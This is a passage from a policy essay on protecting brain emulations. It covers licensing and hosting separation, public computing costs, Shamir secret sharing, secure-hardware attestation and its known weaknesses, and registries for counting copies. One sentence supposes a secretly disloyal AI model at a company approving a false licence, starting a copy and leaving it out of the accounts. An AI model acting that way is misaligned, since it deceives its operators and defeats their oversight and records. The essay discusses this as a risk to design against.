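Three owners give little protection against a government that can give orders to all of them. Under European electricity rules, a state can formally meet the separation requirement while owning both the grid and the power stations, as long as two separate public bodies control them. Sweden, for example, owns its national grid operator and Vattenfall, its largest electricity producer. This separation may be enough to stop the grid operator from favouring Vattenfall's power stations. A similar arrangement would be much less reassuring if one ministry licensed templates and another hosted them, because the same cabinet could instruct both.

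Private ownership would help somewhat, since the government would have to pressure three companies, and one of them might refuse or tell a journalist. Putting the companies in different countries would help more. If Ruth's licensing body were in Switzerland and her host in Canada, neither government could lawfully start her stored template by giving orders only at home. The Canadian government could still seize a copy already running there, and governments that cooperate closely might ask each other for help.

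The companies could also be less independent than their ownership suggests. If all three used AI from the same developer to run their operations, one secretly disloyal model could approve a false licence, start the copy and omit it from the accounts. Each company should probably buy its AI from a different developer, at least for checking the other two.

### Which companies a captor would need

A captor who wanted to run Ruth's stored template would have to buy, bribe or coerce both the licensing body and one host. This is better protection than a single company with an obedient board, but it is weaker than it sounds if two employees are enough, because separation does not stop a licensing clerk and a data centre engineer from working together. Several competing hosts would make such collusion easier, because the captor would need only the least honest of them.

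Separation should make capture easier to notice, because an inspector could check the licensing body's records against the host's and because mergers are usually public. A secret contract between the companies would be harder to find, as would an extra copy that the host left out of the records it showed the inspector.

If a captor took over the scanning, hosting or licensing company, the other two could stop working with it. The licensing body could cancel a host's licences and send its templates to another host without waiting for a court to replace the first host's directors. A court could also reverse an illegal merger. But a host that had already copied a person's template would no longer need the licensing body.

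Somebody would also have to enforce the separation, which is a considerable power. For twelve years one federal judge, Harold Greene, decided which new businesses America's regional telephone companies could enter, although higher courts could overrule him and sometimes did. Lambert (2021) warns in *Tech Platforms and Market Power* that companies under an agency's continuing supervision will try to win special treatment and may end up controlling the agency. An emulation regulator with the power to grant exceptions could let a friendly company own all three businesses.

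Each of the three companies would also gain a veto. The licensing body could keep Ruth in storage, as cautious trustees could, and a sole host could keep her there by charging more than her family could afford.

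## The case for publicly provided computing power

A licensing body can rescue Ruth from a bad host only if another host will take her at a price she can pay. A government could make sure of that by supplying the computers itself or by paying for them.

The argument for publicly provided computing power is that it would strengthen emulations' bargaining position with private hosts. An employee who hates her job can resign and go home. An emulation can't leave, because it runs on its host's chips, and the host can pause or delete it if it refuses to work. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, argues that this is slavery even if the host pays wages. If a man starves because he won't work, nobody has killed him, but somebody has to decide to delete an emulation. If public hosting were available, an emulation could reject a private host's terms and keep running.

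### Why Hanson expects wages to fall to the cost of hardware

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines that someone offers to pay for a copy of an emulated contract lawyer. She is neutral about having copies around, so she agrees if she thinks the copy would find life worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard. The copy could also borrow the price of its computer and repay the loan from its earnings. The same reasoning applies to the next copy, so she keeps agreeing until lawyers' pay has fallen to her minimum. Most emulated lawyers might refuse, but a few willing ones could supply as many lawyers as the market would take. Lawyers' pay would then fall to about the lowest wage any of them accepted.

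Lenders would speed up the fall in wages by financing capable people who would work for very little, because they would be the most likely to repay. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) estimates that almost all wages would be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time 1,000 people had been scanned and engineers had found 1,000 useful adjustments to emulated minds. He doesn't think this would be as grim as it sounds, because emulations need not feel hunger, pain or exhaustion.

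Hanson assumed that emulation would arrive before human-level AI. The emulated workers he describes can at least earn enough to cover their running costs, but if AI comes first, it could push wages far below the cost of hosting Ruth. The research group Epoch AI has published a similar argument about human wages. AI workers can multiply at least as fast as factories can make hardware, which lowers wages unless other capital or technology grows enough to compensate.

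In Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan points out that people who own more than their labour can live on their investments. But full-time hosting would cost Ruth $350 million a year, and she would need about $12 billion, earning 3% after inflation, to pay for it.

### What a guarantee would change

Public hosting would let Ruth, an emulated engineer, refuse work, but it probably wouldn't raise her pay. Suppose hosting someday costs $10 an hour and customers pay $14 an hour for an emulated engineer. If Ruth has nowhere else to run, she has to accept whatever share of the remaining $4 her host offers, even if it offers nothing. If she can run for free on public computers, she can hold out for more. But the customer can then hire a copy of someone else for $10.50, so she may end up out of work rather than better paid.

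A guaranteed allowance of computing power for every copy would raise pay, because no copy would have to work. It would also be unaffordable, since anybody could create a new claim on public money by making another copy. The allowance should therefore belong to each scanned person, whose lawful copies would share it.

Hanson objects to any propping up of emulations' pay. The Overcoming Bias post *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* quotes the economist Paul Krugman on Russian serfdom, which developed mainly in the 16th century, when newly conquered land made labour scarce. When free workers cost barely more than their food and housing, landowners had little reason to enslave peasants. Similarly, if an emulation costs $10 a year to run and earns $100, people will be tempted to run stolen copies on hidden computers. Hanson would rather let wages fall to near subsistence, which removes most of the profit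 from stealing copies.

This is a better argument against a minimum wage than against guaranteed running time, which would leave market wages roughly where they were. It also addresses only slavery for profit, since a low market wage won't deter somebody who wants Ruth's secrets.

### Data centres, vouchers and a right to running time

A government could build a data centre and host people there. This would help Ruth even if every private host refused her, but the government would then control the machines she lived on.

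With vouchers, the government would pay and Ruth or her trustees would choose the host, so officials would never need to hold her template. But if one company owned the only suitable data centre, it could raise its price by the value of the voucher, or turn her away unless the law required it to serve everyone on equal terms.

A legal right to a minimum amount of running time would let someone sue if no one was running Ruth, whoever owned the machines. But courts can't supply 20,000 chips, so the right would achieve little without one of the other policies as well.

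The law would also have to define running time carefully. Hanson expects the cost of an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, so that slow retirement would be very cheap. Slow running wouldn't be cheap on early hardware, because Ruth's whole state has to stay in memory at any speed. Pausing her would save money by freeing the chips for other people. Later, when slow running was cheap, a government that wanted to silence her could run her all year at a thousandth of human speed and say it had never switched her off, although she would have experienced less than nine hours. The guarantee should therefore count the hours she experiences, at a speed that lets her talk to other people.

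### Who gets public computing now

Governments already give researchers and companies access to computing power, and their rules suggest how a public host might choose which emulations to run. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) combines machines at government-funded centres with services from private companies. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NAIRR's pilot has served about 900 research teams and educators since January 2024. The National Science Foundation, which coordinates NAIRR, is now spending $35 million over five years on an operations centre.

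*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) explains how the pilot chooses research projects. Applicants write a proposal of up to three pages. At least two reviewers consider whether the project fits the programme's focus areas, whether the team is ready and able to do the work, and whether the project needs the machines. A committee with representatives from every supplier then matches successful projects to computers for up to 12 months. The NSF counts more than 25 private partners, but they can withdraw, and in January the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Nvidia were all "on pause".

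EuroHPC, a partnership of the EU, European governments and private members, gives companies access to its AI Factories, which are supercomputers with support staff. For the smallest requests, EuroHPC checks eligibility and technical suitability, then serves applicants on a first come, first served basis. Small companies can get up to 50,000 GPU-hours over three months or less, with approval within four working days, according to EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*. An industrial innovation group selects among larger requests (EuroHPC JU, 2025). Up to 30% of EuroHPC's computing time can go to these industrial users, and winners of one EU innovation award get priority without further evaluation.

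California's CalCompute exists only in law so far. Legislation passed in 2025 provides for a publicly owned cloud, ideally within the University of California. A 14-member group would first design it and recommend how to choose users. The plan takes effect only once legislators fund it, which they had not done as of May, according to California Compute, a coalition campaigning for the project. Meanwhile, some of the state's public colleges are setting up their own AI data centres (Echelman, 2026, *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers*).

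Britain's AI Research Resource serves researchers based in the UK. UKRI, the national research funding agency, handles applications and judges them broadly on the project's quality and how well it suits the machines. The best-known machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips.

Ruth would not qualify for any of these programmes. She has no laboratory or company, and she needs computing power to stay alive, not to do research. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* even rules out requests from personal email addresses.

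### What it would cost to host people

The public machines are also too small. The H100-class chips at government-funded centres on NAIRR's January list add up to about 1,360, or 7% of what one copy needs. They couldn't run Ruth at full speed even part of the time, because her state wouldn't fit in their memory. The largest Fast Lane award would last her two and a half hours. JUPITER, a European supercomputer at Jülich in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips with roughly 2.3 petabytes of fast memory in total. It could host one copy if engineers could shrink her state to 2 petabytes, but then nobody else could use it.

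In January the Council of the EU approved a legal change to allow larger public data centres called "gigafactories", which the European Commission expects to hold around 100,000 advanced chips each. Each could host about five copies, or somewhat more with newer chips.

For 1,000 people at $2 per chip-hour, a guarantee might cost:

| Running time for each person | Chips in use | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
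| All the time | 20 million | $350 billion |
| Eight hours a day | 6.7 million | $117 billion |
| One hour a week | 120,000 | $2.1 billion |

Hosting these 1,000 people full-time would take half the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026. Running them in turn, for an hour a week each, would take five JUPITERs and give Ruth only about two days of experience a year. That would still improve her bargaining position, because her host could no longer threaten to keep her from ever waking again, and she could use the hour to speak to her family or a lawyer.

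Even that would cost over $2 million per person each year. Britain's health service normally refuses treatments that cost more than a few tens of thousands of pounds per extra year of good health. A government that applied anything like the same standard to emulations would not pay for Ruth.

Prices could fall a long way before anyone needs the guarantee. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had been doubling about every nine months since 2024, or growing 2.5-fold a year. If the world's stock grew that fast for five years, it would increase by a factor of:

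2.5⁵ ≈ 98

That would be enough for about 200,000 copies instead of 2,000, if memory grew as fast as computing power. Growth has already slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023, so projecting it into the 2040s would be unwise.

More chips wouldn't necessarily make hosting affordable, because AI companies would be bidding for them too. The price per hour would have to fall. At a thousandth of today's price, hosting Ruth would cost $350,000 a year. At a ten-thousandth, it would cost $35,000, which is within the range governments already spend on one person's care. But lower prices would also make it cheaper to run more copies, so the limit of one allowance per scanned person would matter much more.

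### When the government owns the machines

A state that hosts emulated people can switch them off. Under rules like NAIRR's, Ruth's permission to run would expire every year, and reviewers would ask whether she still fitted the programme's focus areas. Bruch reports that NAIRR's new centre is aligned with the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative on AI and science. Such political priorities may be tolerable when the applicant is a chemistry laboratory, but a government could silence an emulated critic by declining to renew her permission to run.

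A government that provided computing power could allocate it to favour its own side. If emulations could vote, a ruling party might host thousands of its supporters and leave its opponents stored but not running. Even opponents who got computing time would know that the government could take it away.

An independent board could make these decisions instead of ministers, but no single authority should choose a majority of its members. Dividing appointments among several authorities doesn't guarantee this. Three authorities choose the 14 members of CalCompute's planning group, but one of them, California's secretary of government operations, whom the governor appoints, chooses eight.

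Giving the board little to decide would be safer still. EuroHPC's queue for small requests is harder to abuse than NAIRR's reviews because staff don't have to judge how worthwhile the applicant's work is. Every scanned person could receive a basic allowance without that judgment, and the board would decide only on extra time. The allowance should continue unless a court stops it, so that Ruth doesn't need new approval each year.

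NAIRR also lets applicants who want only government-funded machines stay hidden from its private partners. An emulation board could go further and assign computing time to numbered templates without knowing whose they were. The host's technicians might still find out, but the board would have trouble singling out a dissident.

Funding is harder to protect, because legislators could leave the board with nothing to spend, much as California's have left CalCompute unfunded. An endowment would make this more difficult, although a determined legislature could probably take it back. At a 3% return, an endowment that provides one person with an hour of computing time a week would require about $70 million.

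### A right to move between hosts

Ruth would depend less on any one government if she could move between public and private hosts in several countries. The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, gives cloud customers a similar right to switch providers. A provider can't demand more than two months' notice and normally has to complete the transfer within 30 days. From January 2027, it also can't charge for switching. But the right belongs to the customer, which might be the firm that was exploiting her. Even if Ruth were the customer, the notice and transfer could take three months, which is a long time to stay with a host that mistreats her.

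An emulation's right to change hosts should belong to the running copy. She would need a private line to an outside advocate, since otherwise the host could claim that she was happy where she was. The advocate would also have to check that nobody had kept restarting her until she asked to leave. The host would then pause her, send her current state to the new host, and delete its own copy once she was running properly there. This would protect the copy that moved, but not any copy the old host had secretly kept.

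To move, an emulated person would also need another host with 20,000 free chips. Keeping that many idle for emergencies would cost $350 million a year. Public research computers could provide the reserve more cheaply if scientists used them every day and agreed to stop whenever someone needed to move. Since a week has 168 hours, the same reserve could also give up to 168 people an hour a week each while they looked for permanent hosts.

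### Capturing a public host

A captor inside the government might need only the official who renewed Ruth's allocation or the minister who controlled the budget to silence her. To run her against her will, they would also need her template, so a separate licensing body should keep it. If Ruth had vouchers and a right to move abroad, the captor would have to cut off her funding and stop any charity or foreign host from taking her in.

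Public programmes leave records that can help outsiders notice abuse. NAIRR publishes the names of its project leaders with details of their allocations. A similar list of emulated people would help journalists notice if somebody disappeared, though many people would reasonably not want to be on it. Refusals of computing time would be harder to recognise as abuse, because there would be too few chips for a long time. An outside auditor could at least check whether officials had moved anyone down the queue.

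If a later government restored Ruth's funding, she would have lost only time, as long as somebody had kept her template safe and officials hadn't copied or questioned her.

Public hosting would also give one authority power over everyone who couldn't pay for a private host, which at first would be almost everybody. If AI keeps emulated people from earning a living, almost all of them could still be unable to pay even after hosting becomes cheap, and a government would have power over them that it has never had over people who can feed themselves.

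## Can control over scans and computers be divided among key holders?

A public host would have less power over Ruth if its staff couldn't open her template without outside help. Whoever stores the template could encrypt it, making it unreadable without a key, and divide the key among, say, nine people in different countries. A captor who seized the file and a data centre would still need several of those people to cooperate.

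Dividing control among key holders would strengthen most of the designs so far, because they depend on somebody obeying a rule. A trustee's veto works only if the company's engineers wait for the trustee's signature, and a licensing body can restrain a host only if the host can't start a template by itself. Forethought's plan for an international AI project explicitly relies on divided control, since six of the nine founding countries would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. MacAskill wants this, "if technically feasible", as a defence in case the US takes over the project's data centres. The US could outvote its allies, but it couldn't decrypt the model without them. For emulation, protecting a stored template this way is feasible, but protecting a running one is much harder.

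### How to split a key

Cutting a key into nine pieces and handing them out would work poorly, because each piece gives away part of the key and losing any one makes the rest useless. Physical locks aren't much better. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) cites a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

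Shamir's solution encodes the secret as a point on a curve. Three points determine a parabola, but infinitely many parabolas pass through any two. To require three holders, the person dividing the secret picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the secret and gives each holder a different point on it. Any three holders can then work out the parabola and find the secret where it crosses the axis.

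Suppose the secret is 5. The arithmetic is modulo 17, which means dividing every result by 17 and keeping only the remainder. With 3 and 2 as the random numbers, the curve is:

f(x) = 5 + 3x + 2x²

f(1) = 10

f(2) = 19, which leaves 2

f(3) = 32, which leaves 15

The three holders receive 10, 2 and 15. To recover the secret, they multiply their shares by 3, −3 and 1, which are the right multipliers for any parabola at these three points:

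3 × 10 − 3 × 2 + 15 = 39, which leaves 5

If only the first two holders combine their shares, they can calculate 30 − 6 = 24 but still need the third share. That share could be any whole number from 0 to 16, and each would give a different secret, so they know no more about the secret than before. A faster computer wouldn't help, because their shares don't contain the missing information. Real systems work the same way, but with a prime number nearly 80 digits long instead of 17.

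The holders can also change their shares without changing the secret. If they switch to the curve 5 + 7x + x², the new shares are 13, 6 and 1. A thief who stole the old shares 10 and 2 last year and steals the new share 1 this year gets 30 − 6 + 1 = 25, which leaves 8 instead of 5. Regular changes therefore stop a thief from slowly collecting enough shares. But three of the old shares still give 5, so the holders have to destroy them, and nobody can prove that they did.

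Shamir also describes a weighted version for a company that signs its cheques with a divided key. Ordinary executives get one share each, vice-presidents get two, and the president gets three and can sign alone. An emulation authority could advertise nine key holders while its chair quietly held enough shares to act alone, so outsiders need to know how many shares each person has. They also need to know who divided the key, since that person has seen all of it. Modern methods avoid this by letting the holders create the key jointly, so nobody ever has the whole key.

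### After the holders say yes

Suppose six of nine holders agree that Ruth should run, and send their shares to her host. The host rebuilds the key, decrypts her template and starts one copy. Because it now has the key and the decrypted file, it can start fifty more without the holders' permission. If the same key protects 10,000 people's templates, the host can decrypt all of them too.

Threshold decryption fixes part of this. Each template has its own file key, and a master key that exists only as shares locks all the file keys. A holder approves Ruth by using their share to compute a partial result, and any six results together unlock her file key and nobody else's. The holders never reveal their shares. The computing takes less than a second because the holders unlock a short key rather than a file of several petabytes, so the main expense is paying six people to examine each request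 properly. This method would work for emulation today, but Ruth still has to trust the host, which ends up with her template in readable form.

To avoid trusting any single host, several hosts could run her together without any of them seeing her template. Each would hold a share of every number in it. Adding two secret numbers is easy, because each host adds its own shares. Multiplying is harder, because the product of two parabolas takes five points to determine instead of three, so the hosts have to exchange messages to reduce the result to a parabola. The template stays secret as long as fewer hosts than the threshold collude.

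An emulation that learns has to keep adjusting its 170 trillion synapses. Suppose the hosts adjust each of them only once a second, with one multiplication each time and 8 bytes for every message. Each host would have to send:

170 × 10¹² × 8 bytes × 8 bits ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁶ bits per second

That would fill about a million 10-gigabit connections. Distance would also cause delays, since a message takes roughly a tenth of a second to cross the Atlantic and return. If the hosts had to exchange messages for every thousandth of a second of Ruth's life, each second of it would take 100 seconds to run. With three hosts using 20,000 chips each, an hour of her experience would cost at least $12 million, not counting the connections. Putting all three hosts in one city would remove most of the delay, but one police force could then raid them all at once.

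Homomorphic encryption lets a single host compute on encrypted data without being able to read it. On ordinary computers this is typically thousands of times slower, and often much worse. Even if it were only a thousand times slower, Ruth would need 20 million chips, half of the world's stock at the end of 2026, and would cost $40 million an hour to run. She would no longer have to trust the host with her secrets, only the people who could decrypt the results. But the host could still run her encrypted template over and over. It would learn nothing from these runs, but she could still suffer in them. The copy-resistant code that Christiano describes would prevent the repeated runs, but it would probably be too expensive.

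### Trusting the chip

Secure hardware is the only method that could plausibly protect a running emulation with tolerable overhead. Some processors, including Nvidia's H100, have a mode that hides the data they are processing from the machine's owner. They also support remote attestation, which lets an outsider verify what software a chip is running. When the chip starts, it computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs that fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer installed. The outsider then checks the signature against the manufacturer's records.

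Ruth's key holders could unlock her template only for chips that report running an approved program. That program would run one copy of her, never save a readable version, and stop after a month unless six holders renewed its permission. This would give the holders some control over the computers as well as the file. Inspectors could use the same reports to count copies.

This protection often slows AI models on a single server by only a few per cent. Protecting an emulation would be harder, because 20,000 chips would have to check each other and encrypt everything they exchanged, which nobody has done on that scale. If this slowed the emulation by 10%, running it would cost an extra $4,000 an hour, a small amount compared with the rest of the bill.

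This method requires trusting a few companies. Nvidia could sign a false report, or the US government could order it to. The approved program might have a flaw. The protection is weakest against somebody with physical access to the machine, which the host always has. In October 2025 academic researchers showed that they could extract the signing keys from some of Intel's latest server processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000, which they attached to the memory. With those keys, they could pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one, and could get round the protection on Nvidia's chips as well. Manufacturers generally don't promise that their chips will resist this kind of attack. Independent guards and cameras in the data centre would make it more difficult, if somebody other than the host employed the guards and ran the cameras.

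### Choosing the threshold

A high threshold makes a template harder to misuse and easier to block. Suppose each of nine holders is corrupt with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chance that at least six are corrupt is:

84 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9³ + 36 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9² + 9 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9 + 0.1⁹ ≈ 0.00006

Four corrupt holders can't open the template, but they can stop the other five from opening it. The chance of at least four is about 0.8%. Other thresholds give:

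| Holders needed, out of nine | Chance that corrupt holders can open the template | Chance that they can block it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | One in a billion |
| 3 | 5.3% | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 0.8% |
| 7 | 0.0003% | 5.3% |
| 9 | One in a billion | 61% |

Requiring six holders looks reasonable. If the wrong people open Ruth's template, nobody can undo it, whereas if holders block access, she usually stays in storage until somebody replaces them. But holders die, forget passwords and lose things. If each has a 10% chance of losing their share, the same calculation gives a 0.8% chance that at least four shares are lost. Ruth would then be permanently lost, because nobody could open her template and scanning destroyed her brain. Requiring seven holders would raise the risk to 5.3%. The holders should therefore check their shares regularly and replace lost ones while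 at least six remain.

All these figures assume that the holders go wrong independently. Suppose instead that one government can give orders to five of the nine, because they are its citizens or its close allies. It needs only one of the remaining four, and the chance that at least one of them is corrupt is:

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

Even a 5% chance that the government ever uses this power raises the overall risk to about 1.7%, roughly 270 times the original figure. With six holders under its orders, the government can open the template without anyone else. Limiting any government to three holders would reduce its chance of opening the template to 1.6%. But it could still block others from opening it if at least one of the other six holders were corrupt, and the chance of that is 47%.

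Holders can have more in common than nationality. If they all work for the same foundation, it might be able to pressure all of them, and if they all store their key shares on the same brand of phone, one software flaw might expose every share.

### The internet's root key

The best-known divided key helps protect the internet's address system. When somebody types a web address, their computer looks up which machine to contact, and digital signatures can show that nobody has tampered with the answer. These signatures form a chain that begins with one root key. An affiliate of ICANN, the American non-profit that coordinates internet addresses, keeps the root key at two sites on opposite coasts of the US.

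Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), each site needs three of its seven "crypto officers" to activate the hardware that holds the key. Another seven people hold shares of a separate key that protects the backups. Five of them can rebuild that key, and all seven must prove every year that they still have their shares. None of these people may be affiliated with ICANN, with the ICANN affiliate that runs the key, or with Verisign, which maintains the top level of the address system. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists only one American among the 14 officers and two among the seven who hold shares.

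The officers meet for public signing ceremonies. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), written by one of the participants, explains that the hardware never connects to a network and can destroy the key if someone tampers with it. Four officers, one more than necessary, came to the east-coast site for the 57th ceremony, according to an officer's account on the blog of LACNIC, the Latin American internet registry. Every officer's smartcard has the same PIN, 11223344, so the security comes from who has the cards and who is watching rather than from secret codes.

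This system has worked since 2010, but it gives the officers less power than it seems to. IANA requires everything needed to activate the hardware to stay inside each site, so the officers take home only the keys to the safe-deposit boxes that hold their cards. In April 2020, when the pandemic stopped them from travelling, several of them posted their keys to ICANN's staff, who held the ceremony while the officers watched online. That was sensible, because much of the internet depends on the signatures. But anyone who seized the building could drill open the boxes, and 13 foreign officers out of 14 couldn't stop them. Ruth's key holders would have to keep their shares at home and accept that a pandemic might delay her.

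The root key is also easier to protect than a template, because it never has to leave its hardware. The officers switch the hardware on for a few hours, sign some short records and switch it off. No signature can be valid for longer than 21 days, so a bad one soon expires. Permission to run Ruth could expire just as quickly, but a host with her readable template could ignore the expiry date.

### Two people for a nuclear launch

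The American military doesn't let anyone be alone with a nuclear weapon. At least two authorised people must be present, and each must know the procedure well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a launch centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers have to turn their keys and switches together, and the controls are too far apart for one person to work them all at once. A launch normally also needs a second crew in another centre to do the same.

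These rules protect well against a rogue officer, but they don't restrain the president, who can order a launch without anybody else's agreement. The officers confirm that the order is genuine, not that it is wise. Key holders for emulation would be no different if they only had to check that a request came from the right office. To protect the dissident, they must be free to refuse a valid order from the head of the government or company, and they must be hard to dismiss when they do.

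People also find ways round locks that slow them down. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said the Air Force kept the missiles' unlocking codes at eight zeros for years because commanders worried more about delays than about unauthorised launches. The Air Force has disputed this. An emulation host would face some of the same pressure if its customers had to wait for six signatures.

### The Bybit and Binance thefts

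In February 2025 thieves took about $1.4 billion from a wallet held by Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. Bybit required several authorised people to approve transfers from the wallet. The thieves had tampered with the software that showed these people what they were signing, so enough of them approved what looked like a routine transfer but actually gave the thieves control of the wallet. The approval requirement worked as designed but did not prevent the theft, because every signer relied on the same display.

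A captor could deceive Ruth's key holders the same way, by showing them a request to move her to a kinder host when the attached file was actually a dissident's template. To prevent this, the holders should check requests on separate equipment with software from different suppliers, and at least one should speak directly to Ruth's advocate.

The thieves who robbed Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, in October 2026 took more than four times as much. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI holds the same North Korean group responsible for both thefts. North Korea denies robbing Binance. According to Binance's own investigation, the attackers deceived employees over several months, took over some of their computers, and used stolen credentials and the company's own signing service to start moving the money (Greig, 2026, *Binance CEO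 says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*). A lawyer quoted in *Gone in 20 minutes* (CNA, 2026) suggested that the attackers may never have stolen the key to the vault, only hijacked the system that controls when the vault pays out.

An emulation project would also have a system like that, because somebody has to receive requests, show them to the key holders and pass the results to the host. Controlling that process may be easier than corrupting six people. Binance also lost time because its staff had to invent procedures for cancelling access during the attack, so key holders should agree on and rehearse such procedures in advance. Even with the delay, Binance and other companies froze about $2.85 billion of the stolen money, but nobody could do the same with a copied template.

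### Keeping a scan secret for decades

The cryptography can fail as well as the key holders. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found flaws in cryptography that the internet relies on while testing unreleased AI models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the cryptography. The companies told the US government first and are withholding their methods. They consider the public in no immediate danger, but plan to move their own systems to newer "post-quantum" standards by the middle of 2027, years ahead of schedule. These flaws don't affect the newer standards, which use different mathematics.

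The companies didn't name the affected methods. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed, and that he advised people to assume the worst about anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. These are the two main older kinds of public-key cryptography, which computers use to agree on keys and sign messages. The root key is an RSA key, and ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) would replace it with an elliptic-curve key, which would also be in doubt if Prince is right.

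ICANN can replace a weak signing key before anybody breaks it. IANA expects to use each root key for about five years, and forging signatures with a retired key does little harm. But a thief can copy an encrypted template now and wait until the encryption can be broken. The US National Security Agency, in the advisory that Tsai quotes, warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Storing Ruth's encrypted template would be cheap. If somebody broke the encryption in 2070, the thief could run her then, even if her trustees had moved to a better method in 2050.

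The newer standards may not last forever either. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" in the long-term mathematics of two of them after separate research published the same week, although that research doesn't break them in practice. Both standards depend on structures called lattices, as do the main forms of homomorphic encryption. One precaution is to encrypt a template with two unrelated methods, so that a thief has to break both.

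Secret sharing offers stronger protection. Shamir's method doesn't depend on any problem being hard to solve, so no mathematical discovery will let five holders recover a secret that requires six. Dividing only the key to an encrypted template doesn't give the template this protection, because a thief might break the encryption without the key. The custodians could instead divide the template itself. Each share would be as large as the original, so nine shares of a three-petabyte template would take up 27 petabytes. The drives might cost two or three million dollars, which is still very little compared with the cost of the scan. Couriers would have to deliver the drives, because anyone who recorded enough shares sent over the internet could reconstruct the template after breaking the connection's encryption.

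This would protect Ruth well until she first ran, but a running copy would still depend on secure hardware. Many chips sign their attestation reports with elliptic-curve keys that the manufacturer built in. If those signatures became easy to forge, any host could pretend to be running the approved program, and the only remedy might be to replace all 20,000 chips.

### Six people before she starts and one host afterwards

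To start a stored template, a captor would need six of the nine key holders to cooperate, or would have to deceive them. That is more people than most trusts or company charters would require, and the holders could live in countries that have no authority over each other. After the first start, the captor might need only the host and someone who could break the security of its chips. Dividing the key therefore protects people in storage much better than people who are running. It also doesn't help if the scanning plant kept a readable copy before anyone encrypted the template, so the holders' representatives should be in the building when the scan finishes.

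A public ceremony makes a request to open a template hard to hide. But a holder can copy a key share without leaving a trace, and six holders meeting privately could open a template without telling the other three. Hardware that could not work without adding to a public record would help expose them. A forged attestation would be harder to notice, although the electricity bill might still show that a second set of 20,000 chips was running.

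If one holder was found to be corrupt, the others could change all the shares, making that holder's old share useless. This would not help once six holders had been corrupt at the same time, because the captor could already have the template.

Any four holders could also keep Ruth in storage indefinitely, and if her permission to run needed monthly renewal, they could pause her too. They wouldn't have to explain themselves, and a court in one country couldn't easily compel holders in four others. The law could require them to give written reasons for refusing and let her family ask for replacements, but new holders can't receive working shares unless six of the existing holders help make them.

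## Can running emulations be registered and counted?

Key holders can decide whether Ruth's template is opened, but afterwards they have to take her host's word for how many copies it is running. Under a registry, every host would enter each copy it ran in a common record, and inspectors would compare that record with the host's chips, contracts and electricity use. Trustees, courts and licensing bodies would all need something like this, because they couldn't enforce a limit of one copy without a way to count copies. The nearest existing designs come from research on how countries could check each other's compliance with AI treaties.

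### What a registry would record

| Entry | Abuse it could reveal | How a host might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Template | Running a dissident whom nobody had licensed | Entering Ruth's number for somebody else's template |
| Consent | Relying on permission that had expired, or that came from an heir | Restarting a copy until she agrees |
| Host | Moving a template to a country its trustees never approved | Letting a foreign customer control the chips remotely |
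| Copies and starts | Running fifty copies under a licence for one | Leaving some of them out |
| Speed | Slowing a critic almost to a standstill | Reporting only an average |
| Purpose | Using copies licensed for engineering in a security ministry | Describing the work vaguely |

Inspectors would find some abuses only by comparing entries. Thirty contracts for one adviser might each look ordinary, but together they would show that thirty government offices had hired the same person. Recording every start would also expose a firm that kept restarting Ruth until she agreed, even if it never ran two copies at once.

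A registry would not detect abuse of a properly registered copy. A host could lawfully run a registered copy of Ruth to check bridge designs, but use part of that time to ask about her friends.

### How many copies fit in a data centre

A host can't run more copies than its chips can hold. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents can run ten copies if each needs 10,000, but only two if each needs 40,000. If the site had registered two copies, an inspector who didn't know how efficient its software was would have to allow for eight unregistered ones.

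Better software would loosen this limit. If engineers cut the requirement tenfold, to 1,000 chips, the same building could hold 100 copies. Inspectors would need to know the most efficient method anyone had found, including any that hosts kept secret.

Pausing makes the number of people even harder to limit. At 20,000 chips a copy, the site's daily capacity is:

100,000 chips × 24 hours ÷ 20,000 chips = 120 hours of running time

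That could be five people for a whole day or 120 people for an hour each. Switching from one person to another might take only a minute or two, since each chip has only 80 gigabytes of memory to refill. If the host could run people at five times human speed on the same chips, those people would experience 600 hours in total.

Auditors can therefore limit total running time much more reliably than the number of minds. Instead of allowing ten copies per person, the law could allow each person 87,600 experienced hours a year, which is what ten copies would use if they never stopped. This would restrain a ruler who wanted a thousand copies of one loyal official, but it would do little to protect the dissident, who might give away a secret after running for only an hour.

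### Checking a known data centre

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspector's job into checking that declared work is genuine and permitted, that known data centres aren't being used for anything else, and that nobody has a secret one. A cheat will target the weakest check. They describe six sources of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think these could eventually be enough, but expect cheats to get round the technical ones until researchers make much more progress.

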